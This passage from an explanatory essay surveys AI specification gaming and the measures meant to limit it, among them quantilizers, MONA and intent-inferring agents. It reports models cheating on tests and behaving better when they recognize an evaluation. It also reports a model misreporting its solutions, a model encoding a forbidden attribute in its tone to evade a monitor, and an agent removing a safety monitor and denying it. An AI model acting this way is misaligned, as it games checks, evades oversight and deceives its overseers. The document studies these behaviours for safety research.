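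Each of the five models in AISI's July 2026 analysis cheated in some of its 475 runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, all from OpenAI, and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, both from Anthropic. With 475 independent runs, chance could move a rate of 12% by about three percentage points in either direction, so these figures don't justify ranking the three OpenAI models. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is harder to attribute to chance.

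AISI found that cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability, and concluded that how developers train a model substantially affects how much it cheats. Its figures are lower bounds because it used a language model monitor to detect cheating, and the monitor may have missed some.

Gray Swan's results from late 2026 vary far more. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. According to Faisal, its definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. The rates therefore include both runs in which the agent achieved the literal goal and runs in which it broke instructions. The figures below for the two GPT-6.2 models and the two Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's tracker, and the rest come from Faisal.

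| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but that can't explain the gap between 4% and 50%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models lead the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organization. They are also among the models that cheat least in Gray Swan's test. Stronger models also gamed software tests less in Zhao and colleagues' SpecBench results.

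More capable models therefore do not always game more, at least by the rates these tests measure. The original argument applies only to agents that choose whatever scores best on the literal text. Astra can probably find at least as many shortcuts as Grok 4.7 but takes far fewer, so developers can evidently influence which of the available actions a model chooses.

Comparisons between models from the same company give some support to the idea that training affects how often models cheat. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. The rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Such a drop can happen without any loss of the ability to cheat. However, newer versions usually differ in both capability and training, and a model that can do more of its tasks honestly has less need for shortcuts. Gray Swan's results can't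 separate the effects of training and capability.

The seven lowest rates in its test all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which also makes the link with capability weaker than it looks. Models from one company share methods and often data, so these seven are not independent cases. Perhaps the two companies put more effort into preventing cheating. None of these tests of language models isolates capability, which would require training models of several sizes in exactly the same way and comparing them on the same tasks, much as Pan and colleagues did with their simulated drivers.

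DeepSeek's two models and the four pairs with reasoning training show that training can also raise the rate of specification gaming. Reinforcement learning with a flawed grader can reward shortcuts, while other kinds of training can discourage them. A company that uses that kind of reinforcement learning to make its model more capable may need to do more of the training that discourages shortcuts to keep the rate from rising.

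Rates also don't measure how much damage each case does. A model that omits a rating link in 14% of conversations is less of a problem than one that deletes shared files in 1% of its tasks. MIRI's survey cites several sources that describe exploits that are more complex and take more steps than earlier ones. AISI warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more harmful, even if they don't cheat more often. The original argument concerns both how often a strong agent departs from what its author expected and what it does when that happens.

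An average can also hide where the cheating happens. Gray Swan's score is a mean over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. People could learn not to give the first model that type of task, but they would have to check everything the second model did.

### What a low score can hide

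Testers can count only the cheating they detect. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared detection methods on programming tasks where agents could write the expected answers directly into a program or edit the test files. A language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Asking the model afterwards is less reliable. In AISI's cyber tests, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. AISI also found that models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, though sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Thaman, by contrast, found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits, but the two studies used different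 models and tasks, and a rationale can present a shortcut as ordinary problem-solving. Someone who reads an agent's plans to predict its behavior therefore can't count on finding the shortcut there.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) examined this with a honeypot, an environment that contains a deliberately tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line to the start of the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

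If this pattern held more widely, a benchmark could seriously understate how often a model cheats in real work. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of test runs as tests and cheats in 7% of them, but cheats in 34% of the rest, which it takes to be real. Testers would measure a cheating rate of 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34% = 12.4%, while users whose tasks never looked like tests would see a rate of 34%.

The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also has more than one possible explanation. A reward-seeking model might avoid shortcuts because it expects a benchmark of behaviour to penalize them. But the added line also implies that the author cares about how the agent works as well as the result, and the model may be acting on that. In the chess experiments, a few words about the purpose of the test changed Astra's behaviour in a similar way.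 Even without the added line, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut less often than Fable 5.1 did, so recognizing the test can't explain all of the improvement unless Fable 5.2 recognized many of those runs as tests unprompted.

On a larger benchmark that peralice was helping to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan had given the two models identical scores. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating happened in two environments. At first, peralice thought the graders had wrongly flagged honest work there, because Fable 5.2's account of its solutions sounded innocent. Looking more closely, peralice then found that the numbers in the account differed slightly from those in the code, and that the difference changed what the solution did.

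peralice gave Fable 5.2 a programming task that was not a honeypot but had exploitable flaws, and raised the target score to make it hard to reach. Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured, and tailored its solution to the test data. Overall, it seemed to exploit weak graders and overstate its results about as much as Opus 5.5 did. If so, its low scores on honeypots partly reflect a change in which flaws it exploits.

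Anthropic's own audits suggest that evaluation awareness is becoming more common. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices would have differed if the model had believed the situation was real, so nobody can use the 43% to correct a measured cheating rate.

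## Keeping literal instructions predictable by limiting the search

The original argument depends on both a literal goal and an agent that searches hard for the best way to meet it. A defender of literal agents can keep the goal but limit the search. The agent still adds nothing to the wording of its instructions, but it considers fewer of the actions that satisfy them, or it no longer picks the one with the highest score. Every such limit prevents a capable agent from achieving some of what it otherwise could.

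### Naming steps instead of results

The help-desk manager could write, "Answer each ticket in order, using these templates." The agent then has little to choose except which template fits. A strong agent would do much the same as a weak one, and the manager could predict from the instruction how the agent would do the work and most of the side effects.

The drawback is that the agent can't use its ability to find a better method. Suppose there are 200 tickets and each takes six minutes to answer, so following the steps takes 20 hours. If one software fault caused 160 of the tickets, a strong agent might repair it in an hour, tell those customers in a single message, and answer the other 40 tickets in four hours. The agent with the templates leaves the fault in place, so the same complaints arrive again next week.

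Marklund and colleagues call objectives that judge results "consequentialist" and objectives that judge the actions themselves "deontological". Training an AI system to imitate people is a deontological example. They point out that with a consequentialist objective, a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer even though nobody can write the steps for doing so.

Steps also limit the search only while they are specific, as these versions of the manager's instruction show.

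| Instruction | What the agent still has to choose |
|---|---|
| "Send template 4 to everyone who reports a failed login." | Which messages report a failed login |
| "Answer each ticket in order, using these templates." | Which template fits each ticket |
| "Deal with each ticket in order." | What to do about each ticket |
| "Bring the number of open tickets to zero." | Everything |

"Deal with each ticket" looks like a step but specifies only a result, so an agent might satisfy it by closing the ticket unanswered. The number of ways to comply also multiplies with each vague step. If an instruction has five such steps, a weak agent that knows three ways to carry out each one has 3⁵ = 243 ways to satisfy the whole instruction, while a more capable agent that knows ten has 10⁵ = 100,000.

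Specific steps can still produce bad results. For example, a customer who writes that the product is smoking might receive the template about charging problems. The manager could have foreseen this by imagining such a ticket. Specific steps also help only if the agent follows them, which DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not do in Thaman's benchmark.

### Accepting the first adequate plan

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often take an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. A satisficing agent searches until it finds a plan that meets a set standard, then stops.

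In the clinic example, the maximizer raised its stated score to 4.90 by giving up all cleaning. Suppose the manager tells a satisficer to accept any plan that scores at least 4.00. It might choose four hours each of treatment, records and cleaning, which is the best possible day, or it might choose the maximizer's plan, depending on which plans it considers first. If the manager raises the minimum to 4.89, every plan that passes leaves less than three minutes for cleaning, so the satisficer behaves almost exactly like a maximizer.

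As with the cauldron, any stage of the agent that still maximizes can determine which adequate plan the agent finds first. Arbital adds that a satisficer might reach its standard by building another agent that maximizes. The rule "find a plan that is good enough" does not exclude this plan, which could be one of the easier ones to find.

For a language model, maximization often happens during training. A user can ask for an adequate result, but reinforcement learning has already strengthened the habits that scored best. If one of those habits was writing special code for individual tests, that may be the first adequate plan the model generates.

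An upper limit helps with some of this. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for a target range instead of a maximum, then use separate performance and safety criteria to choose among the plans that fall within it. The clinic's manager could ask for a stated score of 4 and, as a second criterion, for as many free staff hours as possible. Nine hours of treatment and one of records would score 4 and leave two hours free. Four hours of each would also score 4 but leave four hours free, so the agent would pick the second plan. The staff could spend those hours on cleaning, though the manager never mentioned it. This works because the manager picked a good target, whereas a target of 4.8 would leave the staff only about half an hour.

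### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, designed a form of limited search that comes with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes this design, the quantilizer, which she presented at a conference in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a set of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks these by their score on the stated goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, with more common actions more likely to be picked.

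Suppose the collection contains 10,000 equally common plans for clearing support tickets, and ten of them would do serious harm. Someone who acted in the ordinary way would do harm 0.1% of the time. With q = 0.1, the agent keeps the 1,000 plans with the best scores and picks one at random. At worst, all ten harmful plans are among them, and the agent does harm 1% of the time.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gives the general rule. If D(a) is the probability of action a in ordinary behaviour and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses it, then

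Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

The expected harm from any side effect is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under ordinary behaviour. A maximizer has no such bound. It always chooses the plan that ranks first, even if that plan is harmful, and this may be a plan that no person would ever consider. A quantilizer never chooses a plan that no person would consider, because D(a) is zero for such a plan.

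This responds directly to the premise that the author cannot foresee which option will win. The manager needs to know only how often ordinary behaviour goes wrong, not which ten plans are harmful or what kind of harm they do. Because the agent chooses at random, its exact method becomes harder to guess, but the manager gains an upper limit on bad side effects.

The same arithmetic also limits how often a quantilizer chooses rare good plans. If only one ordinary plan in 1,000 repairs the fault behind the tickets, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose such a plan at most 1% of the time, however high the plan scores.

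The designer can allow better plans by lowering q. *Embedded Agency* compares q to a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it but also increases the risk, until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. The glitchy grader from the discussion of Goodhart's law shows how this can happen. It scores answers perfectly, except that 1% trigger a bug that adds an enormous bonus.

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of choosing an answer with the bug | Average value of the choice |
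|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0 |
| 50% | 2% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.62 |
| 5% | 20% | 1.72 |
| 2% | 50% | 1.33 |
| 1% | 100% | 0 |

The chance of choosing a bugged answer equals the bound in every row, so the guarantee can't be any tighter in general. The grader's scores rise with each row, so a designer who watched only those scores would keep allowing more search.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games with flawed scores. One score rewarded a small car for moving right rather than reaching the finish, and another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. In the third game, video pinball, players can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers learned from recordings of human play, with 380 to 3,835 games per task.

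The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three games. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of the human players at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the car game and in pinball. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, because there the omitted factor could only lower the true score. Carey shows that when a stated score underrates good behaviour instead, either imitation or maximizing has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

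According to *When to use quantilization*, the method is useful only if some fairly common actions do much better than ordinary behaviour as a whole. Otherwise the designer might as well have the agent imitate people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, expects satisficers and quantilizers to perform significantly worse because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where it would have done no harm. It does not expect their benefits to outweigh the drawbacks.

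### What counts as ordinary

The guarantee depends on how often the actions in the underlying collection do harm. If ordinary behaviour does harm 5% of the time, q = 0.1 allows harm up to half the time. Even the 1% in the ticket example adds up over hundreds of tasks.

The manager also has to decide whose behaviour counts as ordinary. Customer-service staff almost never delete databases or repair software. Engineers do both more often, so a collection based on their work would allow both the best plan and the worst one more often.

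MIRI suggests that a quantilizer can avoid building a maximizer if doing so is very unusual in the collection of actions it samples from. That seems right for a help-desk agent, but programmers routinely write and run optimizing software, so the step might be quite ordinary for a coding agent. *Embedded Agency* also notes that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep its own limits when it improves itself or builds another agent.

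MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The limit can weaken, for example, when a plan has several steps. Suppose a harmful plan needs three steps, and a person would take each of them one time in 100. A person would then take all three one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately could take each one a tenth of the time, and so all three one time in 1,000. That is 1,000 times the ordinary rate, instead of 10 times for a single step. Choosing the whole plan in one draw keeps the limit at 10 times, but then the collection must contain complete plans, including how to respond to whatever happens along the way.

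In practice nobody has a list of everything people might do, so developers use a model that predicts what they will do. The KL limit on language models is one example, since the original model learned to predict human text. A quantilizer limits the change for every action, but the KL limit restricts only the average change in behaviour, so it still allows the rare, enormous scores that Kwa and colleagues described.

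Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found another weakness. A careful predictor of people can't rule out much in an unfamiliar situation, so it gives some probability to actions that no person would take, especially if they follow a simple pattern. An optimizing agent can seek out those actions. In their theoretical model, the agent waits for something unprecedented, then switches to a simple strategy that maximizes its reward, which increases the KL divergence only once and by a small amount. Training the predictor on more human behaviour helps extremely slowly, because new situations keep arising.

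The researchers tried a modest version of this with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and another, which they trained further, played a teacher. The teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth half the maximum. The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then gave empty replies, which earned the neutral score each time. When GPT-3.5 compared the conversations, it preferred the trained teacher to the original model only 11.3% of the time, or 15.3% with half the KL budget.

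Both budgets were loose by a quantilizer's standards. The smaller one, 10 units for a whole conversation, matches a quantilizer that keeps about one conversation in 22,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 uses only 2.3 units, so the experiment doesn't show that a tight limit would fail. But Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the predictor overestimated how common this behavior is, and the limit was weaker than it looked.

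One proposed remedy is a predictor that combines several plausible models of a person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns it. If three models put the chance that a manager would delete the database at 2%, 1% and zero, the predictor uses zero. When the models disagree, the predictor's probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. In theory, these requests become rare over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a predictor for a large language model.

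### Approving one step at a time

Google DeepMind's plans are more favourable to a training method that limits how far ahead an agent is rewarded for planning. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to all the reward that follows it, so an agent can learn to do something now that makes cheating possible later. MONA reinforces each action only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The overseer bases that approval on how useful they expect the action to be, without seeing what happens next.

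The first experiment with MONA used a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash that wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Suppose thorough tests and trivially easy ones both earn 0.9, and the model's code then passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the easy ones. Ordinary training favours easy tests because the total reward is 1.9 with them and 1.5 with thorough ones. Under MONA, the reward for the test-writing step is 0.9 either way, so the model has no reason to prefer easy tests.

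The results followed this pattern in ten runs of each method. Models given ordinary training wrote easy tests and poor code that scored highly on them. Models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests but higher on separate, thorough ones.

In the second experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had invented the applications so that cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. With ordinary training, the model's decisions became more accurate than they could have been without nationality, yet the monitor found almost no mentions of it. The model had learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's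 identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its accuracy dropped sharply. Models trained with MONA did about as well as possible without nationality, and swapping it made no difference.

The monitor failed even though the model obeyed the literal rule against mentioning nationality. MONA stopped the trick without anyone having to detect it, because the first step no longer received any reward from the second. Rewording the rule would have required someone to detect the trick first.

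The third experiment used a small grid where a program had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it saw a box go in, but the program could block the camera with one box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for a neural network on this task, taken from the original researchers' published data. With ordinary training, the network cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

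Those MONA runs had a perfect overseer, which Heath replaced with simple models that learned to predict whether an action would lead to cheating. In the best run the agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. These were mostly single runs with at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Longer training might have brought back either the skill or the cheating.

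The overseer must not know the results, because rewarding actions that worked makes the model search again for whatever works. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the rewritten text. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the copy detected the signal.

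An agent trained this way can be predictable to its overseer even when its instruction isn't enough to predict what it will do. It learns plans that the overseer expects to turn out well, and the overseer judges them by what people want, including conditions that the instruction leaves out. The intention still comes from a person and the agent adds nothing to it, but someone who has only the instruction is missing part of that intention.

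MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming experiment, for example, the model could still have written code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Deleting a ticket database is also a single step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, and smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm. A vague step such as "deal with the tickets" is too large for anyone to approve safely. MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to make each step look good to the overseer.

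Limiting the search makes an agent less useful because it rules out good plans that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. AlphaGo's Move 37 looked like a blunder to experts at first, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still catch and correct those systems' cheating.

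### Limits on language models in 2026

Heath's follow-up did not involve language models, and the tests of MONA on Gemini had only two steps, far fewer than an agent takes when it repairs software or works through help desk tickets. Giving a model less time to reason is a much simpler limit, but in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, the reasoning budget affected the rate of gaming much less than reasoning training did. This suggests that much of the search happens during training, so a user who turns down the reasoning effort limits only the search that remains.

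Limiting how an agent selects can work better, as it did in *From Curiosity to Caution*, which chose answers more pessimistically. Picking the best of n answers already has a limit like a quantilizer's, because it makes any particular answer at most n times as likely as it was before selection. Developers can therefore roughly limit surprises by keeping n small.

Besides using a KL limit, developers can stop training early, as Marklund and colleagues note. Under Goldilocks' Law, some level of optimization is worthwhile, but to find it, developers need a measure of quality that the model isn't training on, such as the separate test questions in the legal-reasoning run.

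## Whether acting on inferred intention is more predictable

Limiting the search leaves the agent's literal goal in place. Developers can instead change the goal, so that the agent tries to do what the person giving the instruction probably meant. An agent can understand an intention without acting on it, but if training produces one that acts on its best guess, the help-desk manager no longer has to imagine every way of emptying the ticket list. The manager instead has to predict what the agent will guess.

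### The instruction as evidence

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls it a mistake to build machines that pursue a fixed, known objective. He proposes machines that pursue people's objectives, which the machines can't know for certain and have to learn from evidence. A command is evidence of what someone wants, and so are their choices, the permissions they give and the things they leave alone.

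Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues made this idea precise in 2016 with a framework now called assistance games. In the simplest version, a person and a robot act in the same setting. The robot's job is to maximize the person's reward function, which gives every outcome a value, without knowing what that function is. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have, then updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

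Suppose a manager has asked for zero open tickets by Friday. The agent assigns an 80% probability that the manager mainly wants to help customers, and a 20% probability that only the count matters, perhaps for a report to the board. The manager then spends the morning phoning unhappy customers. Suppose a manager who wants to help would do this half the time, and one who cares only about the count would do it 5% of the time. The probability that this manager wants to help then rises to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05), or about 98%. A literal agent that saw the same calls would still aim only for the count.

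In this framework, a machine with a fixed objective is the extreme case, with no uncertainty left. Russell thinks such a machine is suitable only where people can specify what they want completely and correctly, at least for everything the machine can affect.

### Asking before a drastic step

Suppose nobody has touched 500 of the tickets for a year. Deleting them permanently would save the staff ten hours of reading. The agent estimates a 10% chance that the manager would object, because some of those customers are still waiting, and reconstructing the records would then take 200 hours. Asking would take six minutes, or 0.1 hours, of the manager's time. The agent could also archive the tickets, which the manager could reverse in half an hour.

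| Option | Hours saved if the manager approves | Hours saved if the manager objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 10 | −200 | −11 |
| Leave the tickets alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, and delete only after a yes | 9.9 | −0.1 | 8.9 |
| Archive without asking | 10 | −0.5 | 8.95 |

If deleting and leaving the tickets alone were the only options, the agent would leave them. Once it can ask, asking is far better than either. The ten hours don't affect the choice between asking and deleting, because the agent saves them either way if the manager approves. If p is the chance of an objection, L the loss from an unwanted action and c the cost of a question, asking is better than acting whenever

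p × L > c.

For the deletion, the agent should ask unless the chance of an objection is below 0.1/200, or one in 2,000. For the archive, the threshold is one in five, so the agent can go ahead. The manager can therefore predict that the agent will ask before doing anything that would be very harmful if unwanted, even without knowing which actions the agent will think of.

Uncertainty about its goal doesn't help an agent that has no way to learn more. Russell notes that such an agent can average over the possible goals and then act exactly as if it had a single fixed one. His framework depends on the machine continuing to get information about people's preferences while it works.

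If the manager tries to switch the agent off, the agent is probably doing something unwanted, so an agent that is unsure whether it is right has a reason to let the manager do it. Russell describes this incentive as "nonnegative", so it can be zero, as it would be for an agent already certain it was right.

### When the guess is wrong

Suppose the true chance of an objection is 10%, but the agent puts it at one in 10,000. The agent then calculates an expected loss of 0.02 hours, which is less than the time a question would take, so it deletes the tickets. Its mistake about how likely an objection is keeps it from asking whether there is one. Russell's proof that a robot of this kind won't leave people worse off on average assumes that the robot's starting probabilities are reasonable. If the robot starts by giving some preference a probability of exactly zero, no later evidence can raise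 that probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the starting value.

The agent can also misunderstand how a person's behaviour relates to what the person wants. In Russell's example, a chess player makes a losing move, and a machine that assumed people always choose what is best for them would conclude that the player wanted to lose. To avoid this, the machine needs a realistic model of how people make mistakes.

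This problem affects answers to questions too. In an October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, OpenAI (2025) warned that asking for confirmation of trivial actions can get users into the habit of approving everything. Suppose the manager clicks "yes" on half of the deletions that they would reject if they read the question. On average, asking then saves 9 hours through welcome deletions, loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10 hours to careless approvals, and takes 0.1 hours for the question. That is a net loss of 1.1 hours, so the agent should leave the tickets alone. An agent that took every "yes" at face value would expect to save 8.9 hours.

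Strong optimization can also mislead an agent that acts on inferred intention, because its estimate of what the manager wants is another proxy. If the agent ranks 10,000 plans by how much it expects the manager to like them, it has probably overrated the top plan. The errors may be largest for unusual plans, since the manager has never reacted to anything like them. Russell expects an uncertain robot to avoid changing features of the world whose value it doesn't know, which would rule out many of these plans, but the robot first has to notice that a feature might matter.

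Russell lists several other unsolved problems, including how to weigh the wishes of different people. The manager, the customers and the company's owners may want different things from the same ticket queue. People's preferences also change, and a machine might gradually shift them toward ones that are easier to satisfy. An agent that sent the manager a chart of falling ticket counts every morning might eventually lead the manager to care mostly about the count.

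### What developers ask of their models

Developers of language models describe in ordinary prose how the models should interpret requests, then train them to behave that way, rather than having them work through an assistance game before they act. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to pay attention to underlying goals and unstated standards. For instance, someone who asks for a better title might be glad to get three suggestions, while someone who asks for a proofread probably doesn't want a new argument.

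OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec now has five core values, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company regards faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

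Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that rejects both extremes. A model that follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", namely in cases people didn't fully anticipate. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of theirs. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

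The new Spec also tells the model not to get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. That would forbid the trick in the cauldron story, where an agent that isn't allowed to move much material builds other agents to move it. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Those are also the cases where a user would most need help predicting what the model will do.

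The October 2025 version describes the risk that a model asked to "clean up my desktop" deletes all the files. When a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, OpenAI recommends that it offer to archive them instead, much like the agent with the 500 tickets. If a user seems to have left out a "not", the model should check before doing anything with serious consequences. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

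For longer tasks, that version requires the model and the user to agree on a scope of autonomy: which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants to book a trip to London. Before booking anything, the model proposes the dates, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour time limit. The model must then keep to the agreed scope even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest.

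Another rule required models to keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones. In 2025, users could not override it. According to Mowshowitz, they now can if they do so explicitly, though he relays an assessment from Anthropic's Opus model that this changes little in practice.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. In tests that OpenAI ran before the latest revision, GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. According to Constantin, OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the new version. A week before releasing that version, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

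### Measuring how genie-like an agent is

Schneier on Security proposes a "Genie coefficient" to measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did. People would have to judge the agent by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean.

The proposal distinguishes two ways of failing. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas's wish, misreads the request. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change the user's phone number. A "golem" genie pursues the right goal but does damage on the way. Asked to buy a concert ticket, it might create millions of fake buyers to improve its place in the queue. Neither category includes ordinary errors, such as fetching the figures for the wrong quarter, or cases where an outsider tricks the agent.

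To test an agent, researchers would put it in an isolated copy of a real system and give it tasks with tempting shortcuts that a reasonable person would reject. They might make the same request in several contexts that each call for a different response, and include some tasks that nobody can complete honestly. They would also run the same model in different harnesses to learn which restrictions prevent bad behaviour.

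Scoring would focus on the agent's worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. Suppose that in 100 tasks, one agent fails ten times at a cost of $1 each, and another fails once at a cost of $1,000. By a simple count of failures, the second agent looks ten times better, but it does 100 times as much damage. Under the proposal, researchers would also have to report how much useful work the agent did, because an agent could get a perfect coefficient by refusing every task, stalling or asking endless questions.

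The reasonable-person standard suggests how a manager might predict what an agent that acts on intention will do. Before sending an instruction, the manager could show it to a colleague and ask what they would do. The answer wouldn't reveal a strong agent's method, but it would give some idea of which results the agent should avoid. It is less useful if the agent's idea of "reasonable" differs from the colleague's. Schneier on Security notes that people misunderstand each other more often when their ages, cultures and backgrounds differ, and an AI agent may differ from both the manager and the colleague in less familiar ways.

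### The reply from defenders of literal agents

A defender of literal agents can accept that a good guess is better than a bad shortcut but still object that nobody can tell from the instruction what the agent will guess. The new Model Spec has several pages on how a model should use context such as earlier conversations and memories. Two managers could therefore send the same sentence to the same model and get different behaviour. To predict that behaviour, an auditor would need the sentence, the stored context and some knowledge of how the model combines them.

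OpenAI partly agrees. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that explicit policies make models more predictable, because a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, and specific guidance makes its responses to similar prompts more consistent. The company also rejects the idea that capable models could work everything out from a goal like "be helpful and safe". It expects ambiguity to do more harm as models become more capable and act more independently.

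Errors are also harder to trace when an agent infers intentions. Suppose the help-desk agent gives a customer a $300 refund that the manager didn't want. The agent may have misjudged the customer's complaint, overestimated how much the manager values goodwill, or relied on a generous refund from last year that was a special case. If the agent followed instructions literally, the manager could look for the sentence that allowed the refund, but here there may be no such sentence. The agent will also have to interpret the manager's correction. "You shouldn't have refunded that" might mean no refunds, smaller refunds, or no refunds for this customer.

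The defender's last objection is that agents overreach, and users seem to complain about this a lot. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* presents a 2026 collection of 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, gathered from public posts and labeled by a language model.

| Label | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% |
| Other misalignment | 43.1% |
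| Destructive actions | 17.2% |
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) | 9.1% |
| Unauthorized access | 6.6% |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% |
| Metric spoofing | 2.4% |
| Test tampering | 1.2% |

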